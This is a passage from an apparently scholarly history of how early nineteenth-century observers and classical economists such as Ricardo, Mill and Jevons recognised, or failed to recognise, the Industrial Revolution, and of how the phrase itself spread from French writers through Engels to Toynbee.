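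Over the next five years several authors wrote books about the new industries. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, published *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* in 1832. McCloskey places him among the optimists who, in the economist Joseph Schumpeter's words, "saw vast potentialities looming in the near future". The surgeon Peter Gaskell attacked factory life in *The Manufacturing Population of England* (1833). In 1835 the newspaper editor Edward Baines celebrated the cotton industry in a long history, and the chemist Andrew Ure defended the factory system.

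Coleman (1989), in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, quotes two contemporaries who saw a transformation. Gaskell said that applying steam to machinery had caused "one of the most striking revolutions ever produced" in the condition of half a great nation. Baines thought that the textile inventions had changed manufacturing as much as printing had changed literature. Neither used the full phrase "industrial revolution", but by 1835 admirers and critics broadly agreed on what had happened and when, and were arguing about whether it was good.

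The table sorts all these observers by the three things there were to recognize.

| Year | Observer | What they pointed to | New machines or industries | Faster growth of the whole economy | Growth with no end in sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1767 | Wedgwood | Pottery | yes | – | – |
| 1787 | Price | Knowledge that increases itself | – | – | yes |
| 1789 | Combe | Arkwright's spinning machine | yes | – | – |
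| 1802 | Davy | Science in manufacturing | partly | – | partly |
| 1812 | Southey | Machinery and its effect on the poor | yes | – | – |
| 1814 | Colquhoun | Cotton, wool and steam | yes | partly | – |
| 1815 | Owen | The manufacturing system | yes | – | – |
| 1822 | Liverpool | National wealth since 1792 | – | yes | – |
| 1824 | Huskisson | Cotton exports and Watt's engine | yes | partly | – |
| 1830 | Macaulay | Centuries of improvement | yes | partly | yes |
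| 1832 | Babbage | The potential of machinery | yes | – | partly |
| 1833 | Gaskell | Steam and factory workers | yes | – | – |
| 1835 | Baines | Inventions in cotton | yes | – | – |
| 1835 | Ure | The factory system | yes | – | – |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Macaulay gets "partly" for faster growth because he thought the country was getting steadily richer but did not say that the pace had changed. Price gets "yes" for his claims about knowledge and human happiness, though he made no claim about output.

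Most of them recognized new machines or industries, but so did Malthus and Ricardo. McCloskey's contrast between economists and everyone else therefore holds only for the last column, where the main evidence for it is Price and Macaulay.

### Why the economists saw less

Even so, most of these people found the changes more striking than the leading economists did. Riello and O'Brien note that the classical economists gave technology very little space. Those economists wrote about how income is divided, how resources are best allocated, and which laws and institutions let markets work well.

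Thomas Hodgskin, a radical journalist, made the same complaint in lectures at the London Mechanics' Institution, published in 1827 as *Popular Political Economy*. Smith had credited the invention of machines to the division of labour, and so, Hodgskin argued, had done "little or nothing" to explain how knowledge grows and how it makes labour more productive. Few of Smith's successors thought the subject worth discussing, and those who did treated it as part of the theory of capital. Hodgskin thought this was a mistake, because knowledge and capital grow according to quite different laws. This was a serious point against Ricardo, whose theory gave no reason why knowledge must also run into diminishing returns.

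The other observers were also better placed to see particular changes. Wedgwood and Owen knew what happened inside their own works. Ministers, as Riello and O'Brien point out, followed overseas trade closely and could read the official returns, in which cotton stood out. Macaulay compared his own time with 1720 and with the sixteenth century, which made slow growth easier to see because a bad harvest could hide a decade's growth in income per head but not a century's.

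Many of them were also arguing for a cause. Huskisson and Baines wanted freer trade, and both presented cotton as an industry that had succeeded through competition. Southey and Gaskell wanted to show that factories were ruining the poor. These causes gave them reason to study the mills closely and pay little attention to anything else. Unlike an economist who wanted a theory of the whole country, they did not need to explain what tanners or domestic servants were doing.

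Economists were not the only people who missed the transformation. Riello and O'Brien list Jane Austen, Wordsworth, Coleridge, Keats, Shelley, Byron and Burke among the famous writers who seemed unaware of living in an age of transition, along with most of the aristocracy and most of the population. Much of southern England, East Anglia, Wales, Scotland and Ireland still looked as it had before factories and coal mines. Educated people saw parts of the process and often found them alarming. J. R. McCulloch, a follower of Ricardo, appears both among Riello and O'Brien's classical economists and among the writers who celebrated Britain's technological lead, so the line between economists and the rest was not sharp.

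Foreigners came to Britain to see its industry, and Riello and O'Brien read about ninety of their diaries and travel books, mostly from 1815 to 1851. The visitors marvelled at steam engines and compared factory chimneys to obelisks. They could not always get inside the factories, because owners feared spies, and a Birmingham gunmaker turned away even the King of Saxony. The French economist Michel Chevalier complained that travellers were amazed by the ships on the Thames and the height of the chimneys but never asked what had produced them.

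### The remarks that did not come true

A more general objection to all this evidence is that historians who know what happened look for people who foresaw it. Preachers, poets and pamphleteers published so much in these seventy years that some of them would have sounded prophetic whatever happened next.

One of McCloskey's examples shows how easily this can go wrong. In 1783 the lexicographer Samuel Johnson said that "the age is running mad after innovation". He was complaining that London was about to move its executions from Tyburn to Newgate prison, and he went on to say that men were "to be hanged in a new way". Quoted alone, the first remark sounds like a comment on the new machines, and Johnson did take an interest in new ways of brewing.

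Many confident claims from the same years were wrong. Price was wrong about both war and population. Macaulay enjoyed pointing out two of Southey's mistakes. Southey expected the laws that kept dissenters out of public office to last indefinitely, just before Parliament repealed them. He also wrote that Catholics could not enter Parliament until the Whigs came to power, but a Tory government let them in while his book was being printed.

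William Playfair had worked for James Watt as a draughtsman and went on to invent the line graph and the bar chart, so he knew both steam engines and statistics. Yet he too was thinking about decline. *An Inquiry into the Permanent Causes*, his book on the decline and fall of rich and powerful nations, set out to show how British prosperity "may be prolonged". In 1807, when Napoleon was trying to shut British goods out of Europe, *Britain Independent of Commerce*, by the naturalist William Spence, argued that the nation's wealth came from its own resources and would not suffer even if all its foreign trade disappeared. This claim was never fully tested, but British mills imported all the cotton they spun.

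A reader in 1830 could not know which predictions would fail. Robert Southey, the poet laureate, said that the country was close to ruin, while Thomas Macaulay, a young reviewer, said that it would become immensely rich. Both had impressive credentials, and even Macaulay admitted that the late 1820s had been hard years.

One way to deal with the objection is to ask whether someone could have made the same remark without an Industrial Revolution. Gee and Anderson praised the nation's progress before there were any cotton mills, and writers had predicted its bankruptcy in every generation since 1640. General optimism and general alarm are therefore very weak evidence. Combe's 4,000 threads on one water wheel and Huskisson's export figures are much better evidence because nobody could have reported them in 1750, but they only cover cotton.

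The predictions of endless improvement show the least recognition of the Industrial Revolution. Price argued from Newton and the Bible, and Macaulay from the long history of English progress and of false alarms about debt. Both were right that improvement would continue, but either could have made most of his case in 1750.

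## Economists after Ricardo, 1830 to 1871: failed predictions and slow revision

Price and Macaulay had no economic theory behind their optimism, so they gave economists little reason to abandon Ricardo's. But his theory had testable implications, and some of his colleagues soon decided that it had failed. In January 1831 the Political Economy Club in London, which Ricardo had helped to found, debated whether economists still accepted any of the principles he had introduced. Robert Torrens, who had helped to develop the theory of rent, said economists had given up all the important ones. Yet in 1848 John Stuart Mill restored most of them in what became the standard textbook.

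### What became of Ricardo's predictions

Ricardo expected four things to happen if Britain's population kept growing and the country kept out foreign grain.

| Ricardo's expectation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Corn becomes dearer | Wheat averaged 91 shillings a quarter in the 1810s, 60 in the 1820s, 57 in the 1830s and 56 in the 1840s |
| Landlords take a growing share | Rent rose as a share of farm output until well into the 1830s, but fell as a share of national income |
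| The rate of profit falls | On Allen's estimates, the gross return on capital rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 |
| Real wages stay near subsistence | On Allen's estimates, they were flat from 1800 to 1830, then rose by 0.86 percent a year until 1860 |

The price of corn was the easiest of these to check. Ricardo had formed his views at the end of a long war, and *Ricardo's Thesis on the Constant Rise in Corn Prices* (2017), a blog commentary on Marx, points out that the high prices of those years came partly from the loss of foreign supplies. A general fall in prices after the war also explains some of the later drop in corn prices. Even so, wheat did not become more expensive between 1821 and 1851, although Great Britain's population grew by almost half.

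Two findings about rent after Ricardo seem to conflict, but they can both be right because manufacturing outgrew farming. Douglass North, in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, writes that rent's share of national income fell by half in the decades immediately after Ricardo, though he gives no source for the figure. Reich (1980), in *Empirical and Ideological Elements in the Decline of Ricardian Economics*, finds that rent took a growing share of farm output in England until well into the 1830s. North says that farming shrank from roughly half of national output to under a fifth in a century. If landlords had taken 25 percent of farm output at the start and 30 percent at the end, their share of national income would still have dropped from 12.5 percent to 6. The two shares are the same in Ricardo's wheat example because the whole economy is a farm.

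Economists still judged profits by interest rates, as Smith had. In Mill's time the British government could borrow at a little over 3 percent, and Mill took this as a sign that profits were close to the lowest level at which people would bother to save. So the prediction that failed most clearly seemed at the time to be coming true.

North adds that labour's share of national income rose markedly, but Crafts finds that it hardly changed. Either way, real wages rose after 1830 while the population was growing fast, a combination Ricardo had not expected to last.

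Historians still argue about how far Ricardo meant to make predictions. The economist Mark Blaug accused Samuel Hollander of claiming that Ricardo never made a clear-cut prediction. In *Introduction to Ricardo*, Hollander (1995) rejects the word "never" and says that in Ricardo's theory, growth on scarce land must lower both the rate of profit and the real wage.

Hollander also quotes an exchange that began in 1820, when Malthus objected that anyone who judged profits by the state of the soil alone, even over fifty years, would make serious practical errors. Ricardo called this "disingenuous". He replied that profits depended on how much the last land in use produced, whether because of its natural quality or the skill of the people farming it. That was a fair answer, but his prediction still rested on a guess that skill would improve too slowly.

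### Blaug on Ricardo's followers

Blaug (1927–2011) studied how Ricardo's followers dealt with his failed predictions in his first book, *Ricardian Economics* (1958). Blaug had been a Marxist as a student, but later decided that Marxism's great weakness was that it could explain any event, so none could count against it. According to O'Brien's *Mark Blaug* (2013), Blaug was already criticizing the gap between Ricardo's predictions and the outcome before he read the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a scientific theory must be open to refutation.

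Blaug thought the Corn Laws had given Ricardo's theory a fair test. Parliament restricted grain imports from 1815 to 1846, and the theory predicted that grain prices would rise and profits would fall under those restrictions. By the 1830s the published statistics were beginning to contradict the theory, but Ricardo's followers seldom compared them with its predictions. When they did notice a mismatch, they said temporary causes were hiding the real tendency. The test was not quite as clean as Blaug suggests, because Irish grain came in freely throughout.

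Mill had defended this way of reasoning in an essay of 1836. He argued that an economist works out what would happen if a few causes acted alone, then looks at the facts to find out what other causes were at work. On this view, a failed prediction is a reason to look for a disturbing cause, and not necessarily for a better theory. Mill reasoned this way about corn prices in his textbook. He admitted that the average price had become "decidedly lower" even before Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, and attributed the fall to the very rapid spread of better farming methods over twenty or thirty years. J. R. McCulloch (1789–1864), who did more than anyone to popularize Ricardo, wrote in his textbook of 1825 that the poorer quality of new land must in the long run outweigh all improvements in machinery and farming, but did not say how long that might take.

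Looking for a disturbing cause when a prediction fails is legitimate science. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because Uranus had strayed from its predicted path. Mill's disturbing cause, invention, was also real. But by his own account, inventions had been offsetting the pressure of population since the time of Watt and Arkwright, so it was becoming hard to treat them as a disturbance.

### Mill on the verge of the stationary state

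Mill recalled in his autobiography that his father took him through a complete course of political economy in 1819, when he was thirteen, soon after Ricardo, a close family friend, had published his book. Mill published his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1848 and revised it for six more editions, the last in 1871. In a letter of February 1848, he doubted that it contained any opinion on pure economics that did not follow from Ricardo's.

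Mill recognized the importance of invention. He wrote that people's power over nature was growing without foreseeable limit, and that they were gaining knowledge and putting it to use faster than in any earlier age. His example was the electric telegraph, which had appeared only a few years after the science behind it. He expected "a vast multiplication and long succession" of labour-saving inventions, which left room for "an indefinite increase of capital and production".

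Mill expected new inventions but doubted that they would do much for most people. McCloskey is therefore only partly right to infer from his writings that he took little hope from technical progress. McCloskey quotes an 1845 essay in which Mill treats the people who prophesied such progress as a small and not very plausible minority.

Mill's reason was diminishing returns on land, which he called "the most important proposition in political economy". He compared the limit to a strong elastic band rather than a wall. People feel its pull long before it is fully stretched, and more strongly the further they stretch it. He therefore thought it a serious error to put off thinking about the limit because much of the earth was still uncultivated.

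Yet the same chapter contains most of an argument for lasting growth. Mill observed that manufactured goods had been getting cheaper for two centuries, that the inventions of the last seventy or eighty years had accelerated the fall, and that no one could safely say how far it could continue. If factory workers became productive enough, the country could spare more of them to grow food, and people might be better off even if food became more expensive. He presented this as a possibility, and still treated diminishing returns as the general law, which improvements might suspend for a time.

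Mill also thought that a rich country was always close to the stationary state. Profits in England, he wrote, were "within, as it were, a hand's breadth" of the minimum. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose capitalists own £1,000 million and earn £50 million a year on it, or 5 percent. They save £20 million and spend it on hiring, but there are no extra workers and no better methods, so they only bid up wages. The next year, output stays the same and profit drops to £30 million. If they save another £20 million, profit drops to £10 million, or about 1 percent, the rate that Mill supposed might be just enough to keep people saving. Population growth would slow the fall, but feeding the extra people would make food more expensive, and profits would still reach the minimum.

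Mill thought four things had kept countries from reaching the stationary state. Financial crises destroyed capital every few years, inventions and foreign trade made workers' necessities cheaper, and investors sent much of their money abroad. He did not expect any large European country to reach the stationary state soon, but he thought it would arrive within a few years if all four stopped.

One of the four was cheap imported food, and Mill made a testable forecast about it. He doubted that foreign harvests could keep up with Britain's population, because grain came mainly from land near coasts and navigable rivers, Poland and Russia had little capital to invest in farming, and America had its own fast-growing population to feed. He acknowledged that railways would open up the interior sooner in America than elsewhere, but he underestimated their effect. In the 25 years after his death,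 railways and steamships brought so much prairie wheat to Europe that the British price fell below 23 shillings a quarter in 1894, less than half its average in the 1840s.

Earlier economists had dreaded the stationary state. Mill thought it would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition". He disliked a society in which people were always elbowing past one another, and saw no point in rich people doubling their spending on things that gave them little pleasure. He thought that only poor countries still needed to produce more, and that rich ones needed fewer births, a fairer division of property, and perhaps a limit on how much anyone could inherit. He also wanted to keep some places wild, and hoped people would choose to stop population growth long before they had ploughed up every meadow. In a stationary state, he believed, knowledge and the arts could go on improving,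 and new machines could at last shorten the working day.

In 1848 Mill wrote that it was "questionable" whether all the inventions so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". He said they had let more people live "the same life of drudgery" and had made fortunes for manufacturers. This was reasonable at the time, especially about working hours. But Mill kept the sentence when he revised the chapter to mention the American Civil War. On Allen's figures, real wages had risen by about 29 percent between 1830 and 1860, and Mill himself wrote elsewhere in the book that the condition of labourers was "on the whole improving".

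Joseph Schumpeter, whose verdict McCloskey repeats, said that Mill "had no idea of what the capitalist engine was going to achieve". Mill would probably have replied that he knew it could greatly increase production but did not think that mattered much. He also wrote that "we are always on the verge" of the stationary state and have not reached it only because "the goal itself flies before us". This view is harder to defend, because an economist who held it could watch growth continue for a century without having to admit that anything had changed.

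### Economists who revised sooner

Nassau Senior (1790–1864), Oxford's first professor of political economy, had moved further than Mill by 1836, twelve years before Mill's *Principles* appeared. He kept diminishing returns for farming but said that in manufacturing additional labour becomes more productive. He had already argued against Malthus, in letters published in 1829, that food tends to increase faster than population in a civilized country. Senior therefore accepted that living standards would normally rise as a country grew.

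McCulloch never gave up Ricardo's view of the long run, but he wrote an admiring account of the cotton industry for the *Edinburgh Review* in 1827. He judged a country's prosperity by how fast its wealth was growing. Mill pointed out that if prosperity means high profits, and growth lowers profits, then on McCulloch's principles economic progress "must tend to the extinction of prosperity".

Henry Carey (1793–1879), a Philadelphia publisher turned economist, rejected diminishing returns. He said that settlers begin on thin hillside soils, which are easy to clear, and move to the rich but swampy valleys only when there are enough of them to drain the land. Each new worker should therefore add more than the one before. Mill accepted this for new countries and agreed that earlier economists had stated their law too broadly, but he answered that the land still uncultivated in England or France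 was mostly high and poor. He also pointed out that Carey believed farm produce becomes more expensive as a country advances, which would be odd if it were becoming easier to grow. Mill argued better, but Carey was closer to right about how farming would develop, and both expected food to be more expensive than it turned out to be.

Friedrich List, the German critic of Smith, was less interested in land. His main work, published in 1841, complained that Smith's school studied the exchange of goods and neglected the "productive powers" that create them, such as skills, science, laws and factories. He thought it narrow-minded to use the methods of the time to estimate how many people the earth could feed. List accepted that industry changes a nation's whole economy, and he wanted Germany to use tariffs to follow Britain. He explained how a country could catch up, but he did not estimate how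 fast Britain was growing or give a reason why its growth should never slow down.

Karl Marx (1818–1883) accepted more than any of them. In the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, he and Engels wrote that the bourgeoisie, in barely a century of rule, had created greater productive forces than all earlier generations together. This covers both the new machines and the faster growth of the whole economy. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, a manuscript of the early 1860s, Marx criticized Ricardo for confusing the laws governing the rate of profit with those governing the division between wages and profit. But he still expected the rate of profit to fall, for a different reason. He believed that profit comes only from labour, so capitalists who replaced workers with machines would in time undermine their own profits, and the system would break down.

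North says that Marx, too, got the workers' future wrong. Marx was slightly more careful in *Capital* (1867), where he said that the worker's situation must get worse whether his pay is high or low. This wording made the claim compatible with rising wages, but also much harder to test.

### Stubbornness or caution?

In 1831 it was too early to call Ricardo's theory refuted. Reich's results suggest that landlords were still gaining relative to others in farming, and wages had been flat for a generation. Reich thinks some of the critics had motives other than the evidence. Radicals were using Ricardo's idea that labour is the source of value to argue that employers were robbing their workers, which gave employers' supporters a reason to want a different theory.

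By 1871 that excuse no longer held. Corn was no more expensive than in the 1820s, real wages had risen for forty years, and population had kept growing. Mill knew most of this because he kept his book up to date, discussing the effects of free trade in grain and answering Carey's latest treatise, which had begun to appear in 1858. In *Political Economy*, a chapter on Mill, the Victorian critic Leslie Stephen concluded that Mill had too easily assumed the old doctrines needed only to be modified.

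Mill was right to be cautious about how long invention would keep ahead of population, because neither he nor anyone else had a theory of where inventions come from. He was also right that fewer births would help. English birth rates began a long fall in the late 1870s, a few years after his death. But he was less cautious about diminishing returns. He described diminishing returns and improvement as opposing forces, and by his own account improvement had kept up with population for about eighty years. He still called diminishing returns a law, though it had been the weaker force over that period, and said that improvement could only suspend it. A more even-handed economist with the same facts might have said that growth could stop or could go on indefinitely, and that nobody yet knew which.

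### Jevons and the limits of coal

William Stanley Jevons (1835–1882), who was teaching in Manchester, came closer than Mill to describing the new kind of growth, but predicted that it would end. In *The Coal Question* (1865) he argued that the British economy was growing geometrically and that coal made this possible. He thought Malthus's limit no longer applied because Britain could buy food with the goods that its coal helped to make. "The momentous repeal of the Corn Laws throws us from corn upon coal," he wrote. But coal deposits are not replenished, and miners have to dig deeper every year.

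Mill had already made the point about depth, writing that diminishing returns apply even more strictly to mines than to farms, though improvements in mining were also easier to find. British miners had raised 83.6 million tons of coal in 1861, and Jevons took output to be growing by about 3.5 percent a year, enough to double it in twenty years. At that rate, Britain would need about 2.6 billion tons in 1961 and would mine more than 100 billion tons in 110 years. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that the country had only about 84 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface.

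Jevons calculated the figure of 2,600 million tons a year to show that growth at this rate could not last. He did not believe that anyone would ever dig that much coal. He argued that long before the coal ran out, deeper mines would make it too expensive, and Britain would lose its lead to countries with cheaper coal, above all the United States. He expected this to check the nation's progress within a century, and called that progress "a thing of limited duration". He did not think that more efficient engines would help. Watt's engine had made steam power cheaper by saving fuel, so people had found many more uses for it and burned more coal than before.

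Politicians took the warning seriously. In April 1866 Mill, by then a member of Parliament, told the Commons that the country should pay off its debt while it still had cheap coal. The government also appointed a royal commission to measure how much coal was left.

| Year | Output at Jevons's rate of growth, million tons | Actual British output, million tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 84 | 84 |
| 1871 | 118 | 117 |
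| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1891 | 235 | 185 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 |
| 1961 | 2,607 | about 190 |

Jevons's projection of British coal output was almost exact for ten years. Growth then slowed to a little over 2 percent a year, and output peaked in 1913. He was right that output could not keep growing at 3.5 percent for a century and that the United States would overtake Britain. But British income per head went on rising after coal output began to fall. Power stations came to generate far more electricity from each ton, and drivers, shipowners and later householders switched to oil and gas. Jevons had considered petroleum as a substitute in 1865 but dismissed it because its supply seemed much smaller and less certain than coal's.

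## How the change got its name, 1799 to 1884

Jevons also used the words "industrial revolution" in *The Coal Question*, though only once and in passing. Few English readers had seen the phrase before, but French writers had used it since the 1820s at the latest, and by 1845 Friedrich Engels had made it the name of an epoch. Arnold Toynbee (1852–1883), an Oxford economist and social reformer, made it famous in English with his *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution*, which appeared in 1884, and historians long credited him with coining it.

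Scholars were slow to correct the record. The economist Anna Bezanson discussed early uses of the phrase in a 1922 article. Sir George Clark traced its history again in a short 1953 book. He noted that Engels and Mill had used the phrase, but according to Coleman he still in effect gave Toynbee priority. Coleman gave priority to Engels, as the first writer to use the phrase repeatedly and apply it to an event of great historical importance.

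### A phrase from France

The earliest reported use of the phrase "industrial revolution" is in a letter by Louis-Guillaume Otto, a French diplomat in Berlin, who wrote on 6 July 1799 that one had begun in France. The historian François Crouzet described the letter in 1996, and Riello and O'Brien list Otto first among people who used the phrase. *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap* (Komlos 2003) also mentions such a remark from 1799, without naming Otto. The attribution to Otto and the date therefore seem reliable, but these brief reports leave it unclear what changes he had in mind. He was writing about France, not Britain, and few people probably learned the phrase from a diplomat's letter.

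Komlos suggests that the remark was not a coincidence, because French income per head grew as impressively as British income in the eighteenth century. Otto's letter alone is weak evidence of such growth, because he had no national accounts to consult and, as an official of a government at war, had good reason to announce progress.

Riello and O'Brien's list also includes Jean-Antoine Chaptal, a chemist and former minister, in 1819, and the poet Alphonse de Lamartine in 1836. In 1827 the Paris newspaper *Le Moniteur universel* ran the headline "Grande Révolution Industrielle". Katigbak, who takes this example from Bezanson, says in *The mythic and etymological origins of "The Industrial Revolution"* that the headline concerned local industry. Another early example described changes in Rouen, a textile town in Normandy.

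Coleman considers most of these uses little more than literary comparisons. France had political revolutions in 1789 and 1830, so French writers naturally described new spinning machines as another revolution. They meant that machines had overturned a trade or a town, much as Wedgwood had expected a revolution in pottery.

In his 1837 history of political economy, the economist Adolphe Blanqui applied the phrase to a whole country. He wrote that the industrial revolution "took possession of England", and briefly noted that it had changed society as well as manufacturing. Two years later the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne titled a chapter of his book on Belgian industry "Révolution Industrielle". He thought that France led the world in science and England led it in the industrial revolution, which he believed had taken on a definite character there by 1770.

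Briavoinne's chapter discussed the growth of population, trade and wealth across later eighteenth-century Europe, so he came closer than the other early users of the phrase to applying it to the growth of the whole economy, not just to its machines. But he wrote in French, and his book had little effect on how the British described themselves.

### Engels and the English working class

Engels was 22 when he left Germany for Manchester in November 1842 to work in the office of his father's firm. He already believed that England would have a great social revolution, and what he saw there convinced him that he knew its cause. In an article of 1844 he argued that the most important development in eighteenth-century England was the industrial revolution's creation of the proletariat, the class of wage workers. He developed the argument in *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, published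 in German in 1845.

Engels's book begins by saying it is "well known" that the steam engine and the cotton machines set off an industrial revolution, but this was not well known in England. Coleman did not find the phrase "industrial revolution" in any of Engels's major sources. He notes that even the essayist Thomas Carlyle, whose attacks on industrial England Engels admired enough to translate, did not use it. Engels must have picked it up from French or Belgian writing.

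Hardy points out that although the phrase was continental, the story Engels attached to it was British. British writers had already described the inventions, dated the change and identified the damage. Southey and Gaskell had blamed machinery for a sudden break in the lives of the poor. Engels drew heavily on Gaskell and adopted a picture of country workers who had lived in simple contentment until the machines came.

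Engels gave the name a larger meaning than anyone before him, treating the industrial revolution as an event in world history. He claimed that it mattered as much for England as the political revolution had for France and the philosophical revolution for Germany. He dated its start to 1760 and thought that England had changed at least as much between then and 1844 as France had between the old monarchy and the revolution of 1830.

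For Engels, the industrial revolution mattered because it had created a class of workers who would overthrow the existing order. He did not present it as the start of lasting growth. He also used the phrase "industrial revolution" less often than English readers may suppose. Coleman compared Engels's German text with a widely used modern translation and found that the translators had put the phrase in places where Engels had not.

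Marx adopted the phrase and the idea. Riello and O'Brien list the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848 among the early uses, but Coleman found the phrase only in a draft. Marx did use it in *Capital* (1867), where he gave it a more technical meaning. He argued that the industrial revolution began with machines that took the tool out of the worker's hand, and that the early steam engine had not caused one by itself.

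### Why English writers did without it

John Stuart Mill used the phrase in 1848 to describe the effect of foreign trade on a poor country whose people see little reason to work hard, because they want nothing more than they have. When merchants bring new goods, the people begin to work and save to buy them, and trade brings about "a complete industrial revolution". Mill meant that an idle people had become industrious, and was not referring to what had happened in Lancashire. In later editions he weakened the phrase to "a sort of industrial revolution".

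Mill's example fits one of Coleman's explanations for why the phrase entered English so late, which is that "industry" still usually meant hard work. Adam Smith's example of a sort of industry that could exist only in a great town was a porter. People used "manufactures" or "trade" for what is now called industry, as book titles of the 1830s show. Babbage wrote on the economy of manufactures, Ure on their philosophy, Baines on the history of the cotton manufacture, and Gaskell on the manufacturing population. "Industrial" was rare except in phrases such as "the industrial classes", whose good behaviour a visitor to the Great Exhibition praised in 1851.

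Coleman's other explanation is that the word "revolution" suggested the overthrow of a government, which inventors were not attempting. The word had once meant the turning of a wheel, and after 1688 the English also used it for the overthrow of a king. After 1789 it reminded them of France, where mobs and armies had made revolutions against the government. Macaulay was proud that England had had its "last revolution" in 1688.

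This second explanation is the weaker one. Corfield (2014), in *Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions*, collects many examples of English writers applying the word "revolution" to peaceful changes. Daniel Defoe announced a revolution in trade in 1728, and a writer on roads in 1767 had never seen "a more astonishing Revolution" than the recent one in transport. In 1788 Arthur Young reported that the wool trade was adopting the spinning machines of the cotton trade, and wrote that "a revolution is making". These three wrote before the fall of the Bastille, but Southey in 1812 and Gaskell in 1833 still called the effects of machinery a revolution. English writers seem to have had more trouble with the word "industrial".

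As late as 1865, the English economist Jevons translated *révolution industrielle* as "commercial revolution" when he quoted the Belgian writer Briavoinne on England in 1770. He chose that wording even though he used "industrial revolution" elsewhere in the same book.

The vocabulary changed over the next twenty years, as other countries began to compete with British manufacturers. In 1868 a parliamentary committee worried about the connection between "industrial education" and "industrial progress". In the 1880s the government set up a royal commission on the depression of trade and industry. By then an English audience could associate the words "industrial revolution" with factories.

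### Toynbee's lectures

Toynbee lectured on the industrial revolution at Balliol College, Oxford, from October 1881 to the summer of 1882, and planned a book with that title. He died in March 1883, aged thirty. W. J. Ashley, who had attended the lectures and later became a leading economic historian, helped assemble the book from notes.

Nobody knows where Toynbee found the phrase. He had read Mill and Jevons, but he gave the phrase far more weight than they did. He called *Capital* one of the "great text-books of socialism" at a time when no English translation existed, so he had probably looked at it in French or German. Coleman thinks Toynbee may have met the idea in Engels. In 1940 the Cambridge historian C. R. Fay joked that any Oxford student, asked who invented the term, would answer, "Arnold Toynbee, who got it from Marx". Toynbee may have got it from Marx, but the evidence is circumstantial.

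Unlike Marx and Engels, Toynbee was a devout Christian who hoped that middle-class reformers, helped by the state, would improve workers' lives. According to Howe's *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, Toynbee thought the essential change was from regulation to competition, and saw free trade and new technology as its main features. Hardy describes the lectures as combining two British traditions. Toynbee took a belief in technology and free trade from the admirers of industry, and concern about the poor from its critics. Both the admirers and the critics already agreed that the change had begun suddenly in the late eighteenth century.

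The socialist H. M. Hyndman had used the phrase in this broad sense in *The Historical Basis of Socialism in England* (1883), before Toynbee's book appeared. Hyndman borrowed much of his argument from Marx and Engels, including the comparison with France and Germany. Toynbee had given his lectures earlier, but only to an Oxford audience. Engels's own book did not appear in English until 1887 in New York and 1892 in London.

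Briavoinne used the phrase "industrial revolution" in a survey of European industry, and Marx used it in a theory of machinery, long before Toynbee's lectures. *La révolution industrielle manquée* (Cameron 1990) dismisses it as an unscientific catchphrase made popular by Toynbee, a naive young reformer. That is a fair description of how many English readers came to know the phrase, but it leaves out the earlier uses.

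The term spread quickly after 1884, though not everyone adopted it at once. Henry de Beltgens Gibbins, whose popular history of English industry appeared in 1890, wrote of "this sudden and silent Industrial Revolution". In 1891 the socialist Sidney Webb praised Marx's analysis of the Industrial Revolution. But in 1899 George Townsend Warner, a schoolmaster at Harrow, still introduced the term in his textbook with "as it is sometimes called". By 1914 the Workers' Educational Association was teaching the Industrial Revolution in evening classes across the country, and in 1920 H. G. Wells used the term in his best-selling *Outline of History*.

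Once people had a common name for the change, they could argue about whether it had been sudden. Howe shows that politics influenced their answers. In the early twentieth century, Conservatives who wanted tariffs tended to follow historians such as Ashley, who had come to see the change as a gradual advance that the state had encouraged since the seventeenth century. Free traders tended to prefer Toynbee's account of a sudden break that came as the old regulations were losing their force. The two sides disagreed mainly about who deserved credit for the machines, and less about whether the machines mattered.

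### What the date of a name proves

The first use of a name shows that someone had the idea by then, but not that nobody had it earlier or that many people shared it. Corfield observes that infectious diseases existed long before anyone named them, while unicorns have a name but do not exist. She adds that people usually take a long time to notice and name a slow trend.

The dates of first use are also only the earliest found so far, and a new find could only move them earlier. Historians first traced the phrase to Toynbee in 1884, then back to Engels, to French newspapers of the 1820s, and to Otto. The lack of an English phrase before 1848 is even weaker evidence that people failed to notice the change, because Young, Southey and Gaskell described much of it in other words.

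Subject to those cautions, the table compares how long each step took, measured both from 1769, when Watt and Arkwright took out their patents, and from about 1830, when income per head was beginning to grow by at least 1 percent a year.

| Step | Year | Years after 1769 | Years after 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young sees a "revolution" in spinning wool | 1788 | 19 | 42 before |
| Otto uses the phrase, about France | 1799 | 30 | 31 before |
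| Blanqui applies it to England | 1837 | 68 | 7 |
| Engels makes it an epoch, in German | 1845 | 76 | 15 |
| Mill uses the words in English, in another sense | 1848 | 79 | 18 |
| Toynbee's lectures appear | 1884 | 115 | 54 |
| Wells uses it in a best-seller | 1920 | 151 | 90 |
| Deane and Cole publish an index of eighteenth-century output | 1962 | 193 | 132 |

An alert observer saw a revolution in one trade about twenty years after the patents. Europeans named the national change almost seventy years after them, and the British public took well over a century to adopt the name. Blanqui and Briavoinne were almost on time if we count from the rise in income per head, but they had no figures for it. They were looking back at decades of growth in machinery and trade.

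The delay between Engels and Toynbee mostly reflects the history of two English words and the lack of a translation, so it is weak evidence of how well the British understood their economy. The gap between 1884 and 1962 is better evidence. Toynbee could name the Industrial Revolution, date it and describe its victims, but without a series of national output figures he could not tell how much faster the economy had grown.

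## Historians explain the failure, and a calculation of how visible the change was

By the mid-twentieth century, economists had a name and rough figures for the Industrial Revolution, and some asked how Malthus, Ricardo and Mill could have missed it. They disagreed about whether the classical economists had been blind to the change or there had been little to see. The answer depends partly on how fast the economy was growing, which historians also dispute, and partly on how many years it takes to tell a new trend from a run of good years.

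### Verdicts on the economists

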